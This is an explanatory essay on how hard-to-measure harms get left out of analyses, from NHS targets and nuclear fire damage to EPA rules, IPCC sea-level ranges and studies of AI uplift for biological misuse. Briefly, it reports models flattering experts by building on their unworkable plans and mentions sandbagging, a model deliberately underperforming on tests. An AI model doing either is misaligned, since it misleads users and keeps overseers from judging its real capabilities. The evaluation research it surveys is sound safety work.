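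Reported waiting times in England fell sharply. The share of emergency department patients who stayed longer than four hours fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% between April and June 2004. According to official figures, by March 2003 almost nobody in England had been waiting more than a year for a planned hospital admission. In Scotland, 10% of patients on the waiting list had waited that long, as had 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland, and performance in those countries had not generally improved.

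From 1996, English ambulance services were expected to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, but in 1999–2000 some managed only about 40%. The government then made the target a key part of the star ratings for 2002–03, and by the end of that year even the worst service reached nearly 70%. As with the repair tasks at Texas City, people seem to have responded much more to the reward or threat attached to the target than to the target itself.

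Some of the reported improvement was not real. Inspectors found that a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" their response times. Some records showed a suspicious number of ambulances arriving just within eight minutes and very few just after. In 2004–05 hospitals reported that 96% of emergency patients spent less than four hours in the department, but only 77% of patients surveyed said they had. That was up from 69% two years earlier, so patients did notice some improvement. These are cases of Goodhart's law, in which pressure to improve a measure made it less accurate.

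An eye clinic at one large hospital shifted effort from an unmeasured task to a measured one, as the multitask model predicts. The government had set a target for how long new patients waited for their first appointment, but none for follow-up appointments. The hospital met the target by cancelling and delaying follow-ups. According to its own incident records, 25 patients lost their sight as a result over two years, and Bevan and Hood think the true number was probably higher. The waiting times reported for new patients could have been accurate, so an audit of them would not have revealed the harm to follow-up patients.

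The comparison with the rest of the United Kingdom is decent evidence that targets backed by sanctions reduced waiting. Nicholas Timmins, quoted in an LSE account of Bevan's research, later said there was "no doubt" the approach worked. But other health policies also differed between the four countries, and the trusts supplied many of the figures that determined their ratings. Bevan and Hood were more cautious in 2006. Nobody had systematically audited the data, so they could not say how much of the improvement was real, or how much it had harmed patients whose care fell outside the targets.

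Cases like the eye clinic came to light haphazardly, so their number is weak evidence of how common such diversion was. A broader study that Bevan and Hood cite found no relationship between a hospital's star rating and the quality of its adult intensive care. If hospitals had regularly moved effort from intensive care to the targets, one might expect the highly rated ones to have provided worse intensive care. But a well-managed hospital could do better on both, which would hide any such shift.

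## How a risk without a number comes to be treated as zero

Staff at the English eye clinic could see that follow-up patients were waiting, even though no target covered them. A harm is easier to overlook once an analyst has left it out of a calculation. The analyst may leave it out only because nobody has a figure for it, but people who use the total often treat the missing harm as zero.

### Yankelovich's four steps

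The American pollster Daniel Yankelovich described this process in four steps, which people now call the McNamara fallacy. First, people measure whatever is easy to measure, which he thought was fine as far as it went. Second, they disregard what they can't measure or give it an arbitrary number, which he called artificial and misleading. Third, they presume that whatever is hard to measure is not very important, which he called blindness. Fourth, they say that it does not exist, which he called suicide.

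Writers cite two sources for the passage. Today in Science History, a website that collects quotations, cites Yankelovich's article "Interpreting the New Life Styles", published in the magazine *Sales Management* on 15 November 1971. The blogger Stavrow, in *The McNamara Fallacy*, cites "Corporate Priorities", a 1972 text on the demands facing business. The wordings are so close that Yankelovich probably reused his own passage, which makes the 1971 article more likely to be the original.

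The two versions differ slightly. In the 1971 wording, the second step is to disregard what "can't be measured", while in the 1972 wording it is to disregard what "can't be easily measured". This difference matters because the later version also covers things that people could measure with some effort but neglect. The 1971 passage also opens with a qualification that the 1972 quotation lacks, that the trouble starts when people apply "the McNamara discipline" too literally. Yankelovich was criticising the misuse of a method, not measurement in general.

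Robert McNamara, US secretary of defense from 1961 to 1968, was famous for managing by statistics. *Operational data for the risk management of victim operated explosive devices*, an article on mine clearance, connects the McNamara fallacy with the body counts of the Vietnam War. American commanders were trying to wear the enemy down rather than capture territory, so they measured progress by the number of enemy dead. This gave units a reason to exaggerate the count. Even an accurate count could not have shown whether the South Vietnamese government was gaining support.

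How far McNamara relied on these counts is disputed, so naming the fallacy after him may be a little unfair. In 1962 he said that every quantitative measure showed the United States winning, but by 1967 he was advising President Johnson against further escalation. Two of his former officials, Alain Enthoven and Wayne Smith, wrote in *How Much Is Enough?* (1971) that the Pentagon's systems analysts had little say in how the war was fought. The historian Gregory Daddis argues in *No Sure Victory* (2011) that the army collected many measures besides the body count but never worked out which mattered.

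### The arithmetic of an omission

Imagine a rule that limits a pollutant. It costs $100 million a year, and analysts value the cancers it prevents at $80 million. It also prevents some kidney disease, but nobody knows how much. If U is the value of the kidney disease prevented, in millions of dollars, then

net benefit = 80 + U − 100 = U − 20

An analyst who leaves U blank will publish a net benefit of minus 20, the same as if U were zero. The rule then appears to do more harm than good, although nobody knows whether it does.

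Break-even analysis calculates how large the unquantified benefits would have to be for the rule to justify its cost. Here they would have to be $20 million. If preventing a case of kidney disease is worth $100,000, the rule breaks even by preventing 200 cases a year. If it protects two million people, that is one case a year for every 10,000 people. A kidney specialist who could not estimate the number of cases might still be able to say whether that rate is implausibly high. The US Office of Management and Budget recommended this analysis in Circular A-4, its 2003 guidance to regulators, for rules whose unquantified effects are likely to be important.

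Break-even analysis doesn't always settle whether a rule's benefits exceed its costs. If specialists think the rule could prevent anywhere from 50 to 500 cases, and the break-even point lies inside that range, the answer is still unknown. A rule can also have uncounted costs, such as a substitute chemical that turns out to be toxic, so an analyst who looks only for forgotten benefits will err in the rule's favor. Omitting benefits can matter even when the counted benefits already exceed the costs, because the missing ones might have justified a stricter rule.

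### Fire in American nuclear planning

During the Cold War, American planners calculated how many nuclear weapons they needed based on what each weapon's blast would destroy. They left out fire damage because it was hard to quantify, according to *The Physical Consequences of Nuclear Weapons Use* (Frankel, Scouras and Ullrich, 2015).

The omission of fire damage was probably large. *It Is Certain There Will be Many Firestorms* (Burr, 2004), a collection of declassified documents, reports the historian Lynn Eden's estimate that a 300-kiloton weapon exploding above the Pentagon would engulf 40 to 65 square miles in fire, much more than the blast would wreck. Eden considers it very conservative to say that fire doubles the damage from modern weapons. On that figure, and ignoring overlaps, planners needed only about half as many weapons as they thought to destroy a given area.

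*Whole World on Fire* (Eden, 2004) traces the habit to the Air Force's doctrine of precision bombing, which led it to develop very good predictions of blast and, for many years, none of fire. In *Book Review on Fire*, the physicist Brode (2005) adds that the surveyors sent to Hiroshima and Nagasaki had instructions to quantify blast damage, and that some were annoyed when fire damage got in the way. By the early 1950s, Air Force analysts had a system of "vulnerability numbers" for predicting what blast would do to each kind of target. In a 1953 test in Nevada, staff made a house highly fire-resistant so they could measure the effect of the blast on it.

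Fire damage stayed hard to predict partly because the people running the tests took care to prevent fires. Frankel and colleagues say that blast damage seemed easier to predict because the calculation required less detail about the target, so blast research received generous funding. After years of this, blast was much better understood than fire, which made it even more natural to base plans on blast.

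Some people had seen the problem early. In 1952 analysts at RAND, the Air Force's civilian research arm, expected a five-megaton bomb on a city to cause a firestorm reaching four miles from the explosion. In 1957 John Morse, an adviser at the Atomic Energy Commission, described a Pentagon study that found smaller weapons would be enough if planners counted all the effects of an explosion. Measurement difficulties alone do not easily explain why the Pentagon suppressed the study and, according to Morse, destroyed every copy.

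The objections reached the top of government in 1960, when a new joint planning staff produced the first integrated plan for nuclear war. Secretary of Defense Thomas Gates worried that counting only blast might inflate the number of weapons required. Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the Navy, was certain that many firestorms would occur beyond the area of blast damage. George Kistiakowsky, the White House science adviser, made a similar complaint to President Eisenhower, who said the briefing "frightened the devil out of me". But Eisenhower was about to leave office, and the plan stayed in place.

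The planning staff answered in a study of June 1961 that firestorms "may or may not occur". As evidence they claimed that the Nagasaki bomb had not caused one, which Eden disputes. But even if they were right about Nagasaki, that did not justify leaving fire out. If a firestorm has an even chance of occurring and would double the damage, the average damage is one and a half times the blast figure. By leaving fire out, the staff in effect gave firestorms a probability of zero, even though they believed one might occur.

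In 1983 Brode and his colleague Richard Small argued that planners could predict fire damage about as reliably as blast damage. Their work came close to changing the war plans, but in the early 1990s Vice-Admiral Michael Colley of the planning staff cancelled the research. He told Eden that "fire is gravy", meaning that it just made everything worse, so there was no particular need to measure it.

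Colley had a point when the decision was how to be sure of destroying a target, because an officer who ignores the extra destruction from fire is being cautious. But leaving out fire is not cautious when someone is deciding how many weapons to buy or estimating how many civilians an attack would kill, because it understates the destruction. The same blast figures served several purposes, so whether the omission was cautious depended on how they were used.

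Accounts differ on how much of this was due to measurability. The physicist Zimmerman (2005), in a review also titled *Whole World on Fire*, thinks Eden alleges a conspiracy where there was only bureaucratic inertia, and notes that nobody had reliable methods for calculating mass fires until the 1980s. Brode also doubts there was a conspiracy but agrees with Eden that targeting might have developed differently if fire had received as much early effort as blast. Frankel and colleagues, however, point out that planners had a motive to count fire, since counting it would have made each weapon look more effective, and that they spent years trying to build a tool to predict it. The planners wanted a prediction for each target, and when all of these attempts were judged failures, they used no estimate of fire at all. Yet Frankel and colleagues think existing knowledge would support a rough statistical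 estimate of fire's contribution to overall destruction.

The size of the omission is also still disputed. Zimmerman says that blast destroyed a far greater area of Hiroshima than fire did, whereas Frankel and colleagues say that the burned area extended well beyond the area of damaging blast. The Cipher Brief, a security news site, reports one count in which fire completely destroyed 63% of the buildings and blast alone destroyed only 5%. That count favours Eden's side, although blast may have broken many of the buildings before they burned. In *Response to My Critics*, Eden (2006) admits that she treated a contested scientific question as closed because Brode and the physicist Theodore Postol had persuaded her. She also records that the people who wanted the war plans to account for fire did not succeed.

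### Illnesses other than cancer

American chemical regulators have often left illnesses other than cancer out of their totals because they assess cancer risk by a different method. For a chemical that causes cancer, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) usually assumes that the risk rises in proportion to the dose. If a dose causes one extra cancer in every 10,000 people, a million people exposed to it will have 100 extra cancers, and an economist can put a value on preventing them.

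For most other illnesses, the EPA calculates a reference dose, a daily amount that is unlikely to do appreciable harm over a lifetime. Its scientists typically take the highest dose that did no observed harm to laboratory animals and divide it by safety factors, often ten because people may be more sensitive than animals and another ten because some people are more sensitive than others. With both factors, a dose of 10 milligrams in animals gives a reference dose of 0.1 milligrams. The reference dose is useful for deciding what is safe, but nobody can use it to calculate how many people will fall ill at 0.3 milligrams, so economists have no number of cases to multiply by the dollar value of a case.

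In January 2001 the EPA set a limit of 10 micrograms of arsenic per litre of drinking water. Using a discount rate of 7%, it estimated that the rule would cost about $206 million a year and that the bladder and lung cancers prevented would be worth between $140 million and $198 million. It also listed effects it could not quantify, including heart disease and diabetes, but added nothing to the total for them. The counted benefits were therefore less than the cost. The rule would break even if the uncounted benefits were worth between $8 million and $66 million a year, which seems a small amount for reducing heart disease and diabetes in a country the size of the United States. A limit of 3 micrograms would have been harder to justify. It would have cost about $790 million for counted benefits of at most $490 million, so the uncounted benefits would have had to be worth at least $300 million.

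The EPA could choose the 10-microgram limit because the Safe Drinking Water Act required it to consider benefits that it could not quantify. The economists Jason Burnett and Robert Hahn argued that the benefits did not justify the costs, while the law professor Lisa Heinzerling objected to judging the rule by a total that omitted so many benefits. The incoming Bush administration delayed the rule for review and then kept the limit. By that time, a National Research Council committee had concluded that arsenic caused more cancer than the EPA had estimated. The higher cancer estimates may have done more to save the rule than the list of unquantified benefits.

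In *Science and Decisions* (2009), the Council went on to recommend that agencies estimate the probability of other illnesses much as they do for cancer. Al McGartland, an economist at the EPA, and several colleagues made a similar case in the journal *Science* in 2017. It was already possible to count these illnesses. Since the 1980s, the EPA had been putting a value on the harm that lead does to children. In its 2024 rule on PFAS, a group of long-lasting industrial chemicals, it valued reductions in heart disease and low birth weight, which made up roughly half of the counted benefits. Those benefits totaled about $1.5 billion a year, almost exactly equal to the costs. Had the EPA counted only cancers, as it did in its arsenic analysis, the PFAS rule's benefits would have appeared far smaller than its costs.

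### Sea level and the ice sheets

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, was much more open about what it had left out. In its 2007 report, it projected that the sea would rise by between 18 and 59 centimetres by the 2090s, a range that covered six emissions scenarios and the uncertainty of the models within each. The IPCC stated in the table's heading that the range excluded "future rapid dynamical changes in ice flow". Satellites had recently shown some glaciers in Greenland and Antarctica speeding up and discharging more ice into the sea, but the models of the time could not reproduce this well.

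The IPCC's Fourth Assessment Report assumed that the ice sheets would keep flowing at the rates seen between 1993 and 2003. It calculated that the top of its range for sea-level rise would be 10 to 20 centimetres higher if the flow increased in step with temperature. The report could not rule out larger values, and it gave no best estimate or upper bound.

The caveat could hardly have been more honest, but it was easily lost. The previous report, in 2001, had given a range of 9 to 88 centimetres. Anyone who compared only the top figures would have concluded that the danger had shrunk, just as the evidence from the ice sheets was becoming more worrying. Michael Oppenheimer, himself an IPCC author, and three colleagues argued in "The Limits of Consensus" (2007) that policymakers anchor on numerical estimates of the expected outcome. They wanted the panel to give more weight to possibilities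 on which scientists did not agree.

Later reports filled part of the gap. The 2013 report included rapid ice flow and gave a likely range of 26 to 82 centimetres for the end of the century, although its emissions scenarios and baseline years also differed from those of the 2007 report. In 2021 the panel gave a likely range and added, with low confidence, that a rise approaching two metres by 2100 was possible under very high emissions. An engineer designing a coastal power station could now plan for the kind of figure that the 2007 table omitted.

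The planning staff of 1961 mentioned fire in a secret study and then ignored it, so their statement did not help outsiders. The EPA's list of illnesses did more good because the law required officials to consider it. The IPCC's caveat was public and prominent, but nobody had a duty to act on it, and a planner who needed a single figure to set the height of a sea wall would probably have used the 59 centimetres. Stating an omission seems to work best when someone who uses the analysis has to respond to it, or when the statement includes a rough estimate of the omission's size.

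### When a guess misleads more than a blank

Yankelovich objects in his second step to arbitrary figures as well as omissions, so analysts should not always put in a number. In the pollution example, entering $25 million for kidney disease on no particular evidence changes the result from minus $20 million to plus $5 million. Readers can see when an item is blank, but they are less likely to notice that one item in a long table is made up. An agency that wants its rule to pass has good reason to choose $25 million rather than $15 million, which would leave the result negative. The $300 million highway credit that rescued the Chehalis dams had much the same effect.

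The sea-level case is a milder warning. In 2007 the oceanographer Stefan Rahmstorf published a projection of 50 to 140 centimetres by 2100, based on how fast the sea had risen in the past as the world warmed. His projection would have filled the IPCC's gap, but in 2013 the panel reviewed such methods and expressed low confidence in their projections. If it had adopted his range in 2007, it would have replaced a range known to be incomplete with one based on a doubtful method.

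A similar argument arose over city fires once scientists put numbers on them. In 1983 a team that included the astronomer Carl Sagan calculated that smoke and dust from a nuclear war could block enough sunlight to keep land temperatures below freezing for months. According to Frankel and colleagues, critics objected to how the team had handled clouds, rain and the behaviour of smoke. Closer study of how much fuel cities contain suggested the effects might be far milder. The published curves looked much more exact than the knowledge behind them. But critics could challenge the specific assumptions used to produce them, which had been impossible while war planners said nothing about fire. The argument has continued since the Cold War, and the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) devotes a chapter to how such fires behave and what they emit.

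## How AI uplift in biology is measured

War planners left fire out of their calculations because they had no accepted way to predict it. Researchers who study AI and biological weapons have several ways to measure uplift, but the results differ widely. In one study from February 2026, novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices without it at biology tasks on a computer. In a trial by Hong and colleagues from the same month, novices with AI were no more likely than those without it to complete the core steps in a real laboratory.

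The methods can be roughly ranked by how close they come to what an attacker would have to do. In the least realistic tests, researchers put questions to a model. In more realistic ones, they watch people use a model for tasks on a computer, or have experts grade the plans that people write with its help. In the most realistic, people do physical work in a wet lab, though even this is far from an attack.

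### Questions for a model

The Virology Capabilities Test, developed by the Massachusetts non-profit SecureBio, is a widely used set of 322 questions about laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, about three dozen leading experts averaged 22% on the portions they took, while recent models working alone scored between 55% and 61%. OpenAI's o3 model had already done better than 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialties in 2025, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models.

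Researchers observe only whether the model answers the questions correctly. To infer danger from the score, they have to assume that a user would know what to ask, recognise a good answer and have the manual skill to carry it out. Hong and colleagues point out that experts write these questions in technical language, yet people often treat the scores as a guide to what a novice could do. A beginner probably won't notice an error that a virologist might catch.

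A low score on such a test is more informative than a high one. When models scored below experts, a developer could argue that the models had little expertise to pass on. That argument fails once a model outscores experts, but the high score doesn't show that a beginner could use the model's knowledge. METR says that models now outperform experts on most biology benchmarks, often within months of a benchmark's release. Developers can no longer use those benchmarks to rule out a risk, though the questions are as sound as before.

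### People with AI at a computer

Researchers can test part of this assumption by giving the model to a person. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang et al., 2026) compared novices with and without AI on tasks from eight biology benchmarks. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months. Another 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, did longer coding tasks, typically one each. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also outscored experts on three of the four benchmarks with expert scores.

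A novice can have a large uplift ratio and still score low. If a novice answers 5% of questions correctly alone and 20% with AI, the ratio is 4, but she still gets four out of five wrong. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with AI scored 28%, better than the experts but only about half of what recent models scored by themselves. Differences between the models may explain some of that gap, but Zhang and colleagues also found that models alone often did better than the novices who used them.

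The person using the model therefore often lowered its performance. Measured uplift depends on the user as well as the model, and someone with more practice might get much more out of the same software. Only ten people did the written tasks, so the results may depend a good deal on who they were. The study also didn't require anyone to keep cells alive in a dish.

### Plans on paper

Another method is to ask people to write a plan for a laboratory project and have experts grade it. OpenAI did this in 2024 with 50 biology experts and 50 students. Access to GPT-4 raised the accuracy of the experts' answers by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and that of the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. OpenAI gave participants a research version of the model with fewer safeguards. In a RAND exercise that year, participants planned attacks with public versions of two models,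 and refusals hindered them. A poor plan from such an exercise might mean that the model lacked useful information, or that refusals kept participants from getting it. The difference matters if an attacker can get around the refusals.

Anthropic has run similar tests with newer models. Hindustan Times reports that, compared with biologists who had only the internet, those with doctoral-level training who used Anthropic's Mythos and Opus models worked much faster and wrote better protocols for difficult virology experiments. Yet every protocol contained an error that would have made it fail. When Anthropic asked experts to plan a catastrophic biological agent with Mythos, graders found flaws in even the best plans. Anthropic's evaluators noticed that the models tended to elaborate on an expert's unworkable idea instead of advising against it.

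A plan can improve and still fail, which makes its grade hard to interpret. Suppose a project has ten steps and a mistake in any one of them ruins it. A model that raises the average plan from five correct steps to nine greatly improves the grade, but the project still fails if the worker follows the plan exactly. Laboratory workers seldom do, however. They notice that something has gone wrong and try again, so a plan with one fatal error might be good enough for a patient and skilled person. Graders who see only the written plan cannot tell how many of the remaining errors its author could fix in the laboratory.

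### Novices in a laboratory

Until 2026, public wet-lab studies of uplift were small or short. In a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to get bacteria to make a precursor of insulin. Some had an AI model and the others had only the internet. The researchers saw some sign that AI helped, but with ten people the result could easily have been due to chance.

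The trial by Hong and colleagues was much larger and ran between June and August 2025. Most of its 153 participants were undergraduates, and about half were in biological fields, but none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant techniques. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either AI and the internet or the internet alone. The laboratory held 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The AI group could use the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. All participants received four hours of training in using AI before learning their group.

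The five tasks were to measure tiny volumes of liquid accurately, grow human cells, assemble DNA, produce a harmless virus and measure a quantity of RNA. The middle three made up the core sequence. Staff told participants what to achieve but not how, and left them to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. Participants could make as many attempts as they liked. The people who graded their samples did not know who had used AI.

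The four completions with AI and five without it give a risk ratio below 1:

success rate with AI = 4 ÷ 77 = 5.2%

success rate without AI = 5 ÷ 76 = 6.6%

risk ratio = 5.2% ÷ 6.6% = 0.79

The success rate was about a fifth lower in the AI group, but the 95% interval for the ratio, roughly the range of true ratios that fit the data, runs from 0.24 to 2.62. AI might have cut the success rate by three quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half. If two more people in the AI group had finished, the ratio would have been 1.18, and AI would have appeared to help slightly.

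The trial was this imprecise because the tasks were much harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Subject experts and experienced forecasters, surveyed separately, predicted 12% and 27%. There were so few successes that the trial had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect even if AI had tripled the odds of success. The main result therefore counts against the very large effect that the researchers had planned for, but it does not show that AI made no difference.

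The researchers also chose a one-sided statistical test, which can show that AI helped but not that it hindered. This is sensible for a study of misuse, but a study of whether AI advice makes beginners worse at laboratory work would need a different test.

### Signs of a smaller benefit

AI users did better than the internet group at four of the five individual tasks. The difference was clearest in growing cells, where 68.8% of AI users succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. AI users also succeeded about six days sooner on average. Among the 128 people who attended nearly all the sessions, the gap was wider, at 79.7% against 62.5%, and statistically significant. However, Hong and colleagues tested several tasks without adjusting for the number of tests, so this result is weaker evidence than it would be from a single test.

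Which task showed the most uplift depends on whether one expresses uplift as a difference or a ratio. For growing cells, the difference in success rates was 13.6 percentage points and the risk ratio was 1.25. For measuring RNA, the difference was only 3.8 points, but the ratio was 1.58 because few people in either group succeeded. Ranking the tasks by ratio would put RNA first, though AI seems to have enabled more people to grow cells than to measure RNA. Neither result was statistically significant across all participants, so the ranking might change in another trial.

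Because so few people completed the core sequence, the researchers later combined all five tasks in one statistical model. This gave a risk ratio of 1.42 for a typical task of this kind, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62, and a probability of about 86% that AI helps at all. For the core sequence, the risk ratio was 1.32. Applied to the internet group's success rate of 6.6%, that would mean about 8.7% with AI, or about two extra successes per hundred people.

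The model's estimate of 1.32 is higher than the observed ratio of 0.79 because it draws on results from the tasks where AI users did better. This is reasonable if the tasks are similar enough for success at one to help predict success at another. It is less convincing for DNA assembly, where AI users did slightly worse and turned out to have a particular problem with bad advice.

Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into smaller steps. AI users outnumbered internet users at 21 of the 22 steps, the exception being the last step of DNA assembly. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary from the non-profit that ran the trial, gives 16 out of 17, presumably because it counts the steps differently. Both counts make the evidence look stronger than it is, because the steps within a task depend on each other. Anyone who reaches the fifth step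 has already passed the first four, so an early lead tends to carry through. A statistical analysis of how far people got in each task found suggestive but not conclusive evidence that AI helped, putting the probability at between 81% and 96%.

People who used AI heavily did no better at growing cells than those who used it little. Two in five AI users never uploaded a picture to a model, although pictures can help diagnose a failed experiment. Both the AI group and the internet group named YouTube as the most helpful resource. During the trial, AI users became less convinced that AI was helping them, while the internet group became more convinced that it would have helped.

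### Bad advice or unskilled hands

One explanation for the weak result is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the skill people gain through practice and cannot easily get from text. Another is that the models gave bad advice. Better models might correct the advice fairly quickly but still leave much of the need for tacit knowledge.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), an analysis by SecureBio and RAND, re-examined the trial's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks, looking closely at DNA assembly. Before any lab work, participants had to pick the right pieces of DNA from a collection and choose a way to join them. These steps can be done entirely on a computer, so AI ought to be useful.

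In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 AI users who requested materials asked for the right ones. Only 12 completed the task, which suggested that most people failed at the bench. But Rodriguez and colleagues found that many of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA, only some of them correct. According to the notebooks, 27 people used a wrong combination in their final attempt, and four more had the right pieces but used the wrong method. That left 29 of the 60 who could have succeeded. This revision raises the success rate at the bench from 21% (12 of 56) to 41% (12 of 29).

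Rodriguez and colleagues treat 41% as an upper estimate, because the people who chose wrongly might also have failed at the bench. But their count weakens the argument that poor bench skills explain nearly all the failures. They report that models frequently gave incorrect advice. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". This is consistent with Hong and colleagues' finding that AI users first requested DNA-assembly materials sooner than the internet group but requested correct materials at a similar rate.

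Some of the 27 wrong choices may have been made by participants who misread or ignored good advice from the models. The internet group had no AI advice to mislead them, yet their success rate at the whole task was only slightly higher, at 18% against 16%. Measuring how much harm the bad advice did would require the same recount of the internet group's choices.

The recount also shows a weakness in the data on intermediate steps. Participants could pass one step, "requested the correct materials", by ordering the right items along with several wrong ones. If AI users tended to order a wider range of items, the data would overstate their progress.

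Rodriguez and colleagues say that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes they found and handle badly worded questions better. They think future trials could find greater uplift. That seems likely for choosing DNA, though better answers are still evidence from lower down the ladder. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who has collected oral histories from Cold War weapons scientists, told Hindustan Times that people who need a model's help will not know when its advice is bad. Better models would reduce this problem but perhaps not remove it.

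### No figures for accidents

Wrong advice can ruin an experiment or hurt the person doing it. The paper by Hong and colleagues and its supplementary tables give no count of spills, exposures or injuries for either group, so readers cannot tell from them whether any occurred or whether the laboratory kept a record. The paper describes only precautions: participants had to complete safety training, the human cells had tested negative for pathogens, and the bacteria and virus were kinds that do not cause disease.

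Despite this omission, the researchers were interested in the participants' experience. Each day, participants rated how frustrating and physically demanding they found every task they worked on, and the supplement includes the weekly averages. Researchers could still search the notebooks for mishaps, as Rodriguez and colleagues did for choices of DNA, although a participant who knocked over a flask may not have written it down.

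### From a harmless virus to an attack

The trial left out much of what an attacker would have to do. Active Site provided a stocked laboratory and paid people to spend eight weeks in it, so participants did not have to buy materials or set up equipment. They also completed the steps separately instead of using the product of one in the next. Nine people completed the core tasks under these conditions, but Hong and colleagues warn against concluding that they could have carried out such a project on their own.

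It is less clear whether these simplifications make uplift look too large or too small. AI might help greatly with ordering supplies and setting up a laboratory, in which case the trial missed some of its effect. Or an attacker might fail at those stages even with AI, so help with later steps would make no difference. METR's post, by a co-author of the trial, suggests that trials could underestimate what AI does in practice, because many participants may be slow to learn to use it well and outside developers may need months to build useful tools on top of a new model. But the trial removed the classifiers that an ordinary user would face, which would tend to make the measured effect larger.

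According to Hindustan Times, no published experiment has tested whether AI can help someone with the later stages, which are making a virus or bacterium that causes disease and keeping production going long enough to make a weapon at scale. Such an experiment would probably violate the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans these weapons, so more money would not fill this gap in the evidence. The ban also limits more modest work. A Microsoft team used a computer to design modified DNA sequences that might evade DNA suppliers' checks. After a warning that making them might look like weapons development, the team never made any to see whether they worked.

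Forecasters have tried to estimate what uplift in a trial implies about real-world risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, respondents predicted that a fivefold uplift in a repeat of the trial would go with a doubled likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Nobody has observed this relationship. The figures would fit if a quarter of the risk rose in proportion to what novices can do and the rest stayed the same, since 0.75 + (0.25 × 5) = 2. But the respondents may have reasoned differently, for instance by taking strong uplift as a sign that AI had become more capable in general.

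Trained biologists may be more worrying users than novices, because they can spot a model's mistakes and have fewer skills to learn. Cassidy Nelson of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, told Hindustan Times that people with advanced degrees in biology might have a better chance of benefiting from AI. Yet there seems to be no published wet-lab trial of uplift among experts. METR says such a trial would be difficult because experts are harder to recruit than novices, success is harder to define when the research is new, and the work needs closer oversight.

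Measurability influences what researchers study even within misuse research. Novices are a reasonable group to test because there are so many of them, but they are also the group that a laboratory can recruit by advertising at local universities. Finding little uplift among novices gives only limited reassurance about a graduate student with a few years of laboratory experience.

### Results that arrive late

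METR estimates that the trial cost $1.9 million and says it took four people more than a year. It estimates that LAB-Bench, a set of biology questions for models, cost more, at $2.9 million, and that the Virology Capabilities Test cost much less, at $0.4 million. METR therefore considers a shortage of people who can run such trials a bigger obstacle than money. Developers can also rerun a benchmark on each new model within days, whereas repeating the trial requires new participants to spend weeks in a laboratory.

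Models change faster than trials like this can be run and published. METR counts four frontier models released during the trial. Participants gained access to GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and to Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the trial ended. The paper came out in February 2026 and the analysis of the transcripts in November. By then, the evidence about bad advice concerned models more than a year old. Active Site planned to publish a follow-up trial later in 2026, but Hindustan Times said models would probably have improved again by that time.

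METR proposes running trials about twice a year to check the benchmarks, which developers would continue to run on every model in between. This would require researchers to know how benchmark scores correspond to success rates in a laboratory. One large trial with nine successes provides little evidence of that relationship, which may well change as people become more used to working with AI. The proposal also assumes that a developer can tighten safeguards if a trial finds more uplift than the benchmarks suggested. A developer can do this for a model that runs on its own computers, but METR accepts that it would not work for a release that the developer cannot reverse.

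## How uplift results decide which risks developers and governments act on

Anthropic tightened its safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025, a month before the trial by Hong and colleagues began. The company could no longer rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would help a novice in a laboratory, though it had no proof that it would. A developer can therefore act on inconclusive test results, provided it has already decided which danger to test for.

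### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI sets out how it makes that earlier decision in version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, from April 2025. If a capability creates a risk that meets five criteria, the company may make the capability a "Tracked Category", which means testing for it at each major release and preparing safeguards in advance. The risk must be severe, net new and either immediate or impossible to remedy. An outcome can count as net new even if older tools could achieve it, as long as AI makes it possible on a larger scale, at a lower cost or for a different type of attacker. The risk must also be plausible, which OpenAI takes to mean that someone can identify a causal path from the capability to a severe harm. Finally, it must be measurable, meaning OpenAI can "construct or adopt" tests of capabilities that "closely track the potential for the severe harm".

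"Measurable" here describes the model more than the harm. OpenAI can call a risk measurable if it has a proxy for it or could build one, without counting attacks or estimating how likely they are. On that reading, the effect of AI on laboratory accidents might well qualify, since benchmarks for laboratory safety already exist. But "closely track" could also be a demanding standard, and biology benchmarks that overestimate what novices can do at the bench might not meet it. OpenAI decides how closely a proxy must track the risk.

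OpenAI acknowledges that Meta's Frontier AI Framework, published two months earlier, partly informed these criteria. Meta's four criteria closely match all of OpenAI's except measurability, which Meta does not list separately. But Meta counts a risk as plausible only if testers can simulate a scenario that leads to the harm, so its framework also excludes risks that nobody can test.

OpenAI reorganised its list when it adopted the criteria. It had tracked "model autonomy" as one category. In version 2 it kept tracking AI self-improvement, but moved long-range autonomy and self-replication to its Research Categories because it thought their threat models were too immature. Nuclear and radiological risks are also in the Research Categories. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework and, according to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), now handles it through rules on political campaigning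 and investigations of misuse.

A Research Category can still affect decisions. For example, OpenAI does not yet track sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. But it tells its testers either to find a method that overcomes the problem or to assume a cautiously high upper limit for what the model can do, in place of the missing measurement.

Laboratory accidents are in neither set of categories. The lack of a metric alone would not have kept them out of the Research Categories, which OpenAI created partly for capabilities it cannot yet measure rigorously.

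### Help with laboratory work, harm from weapons

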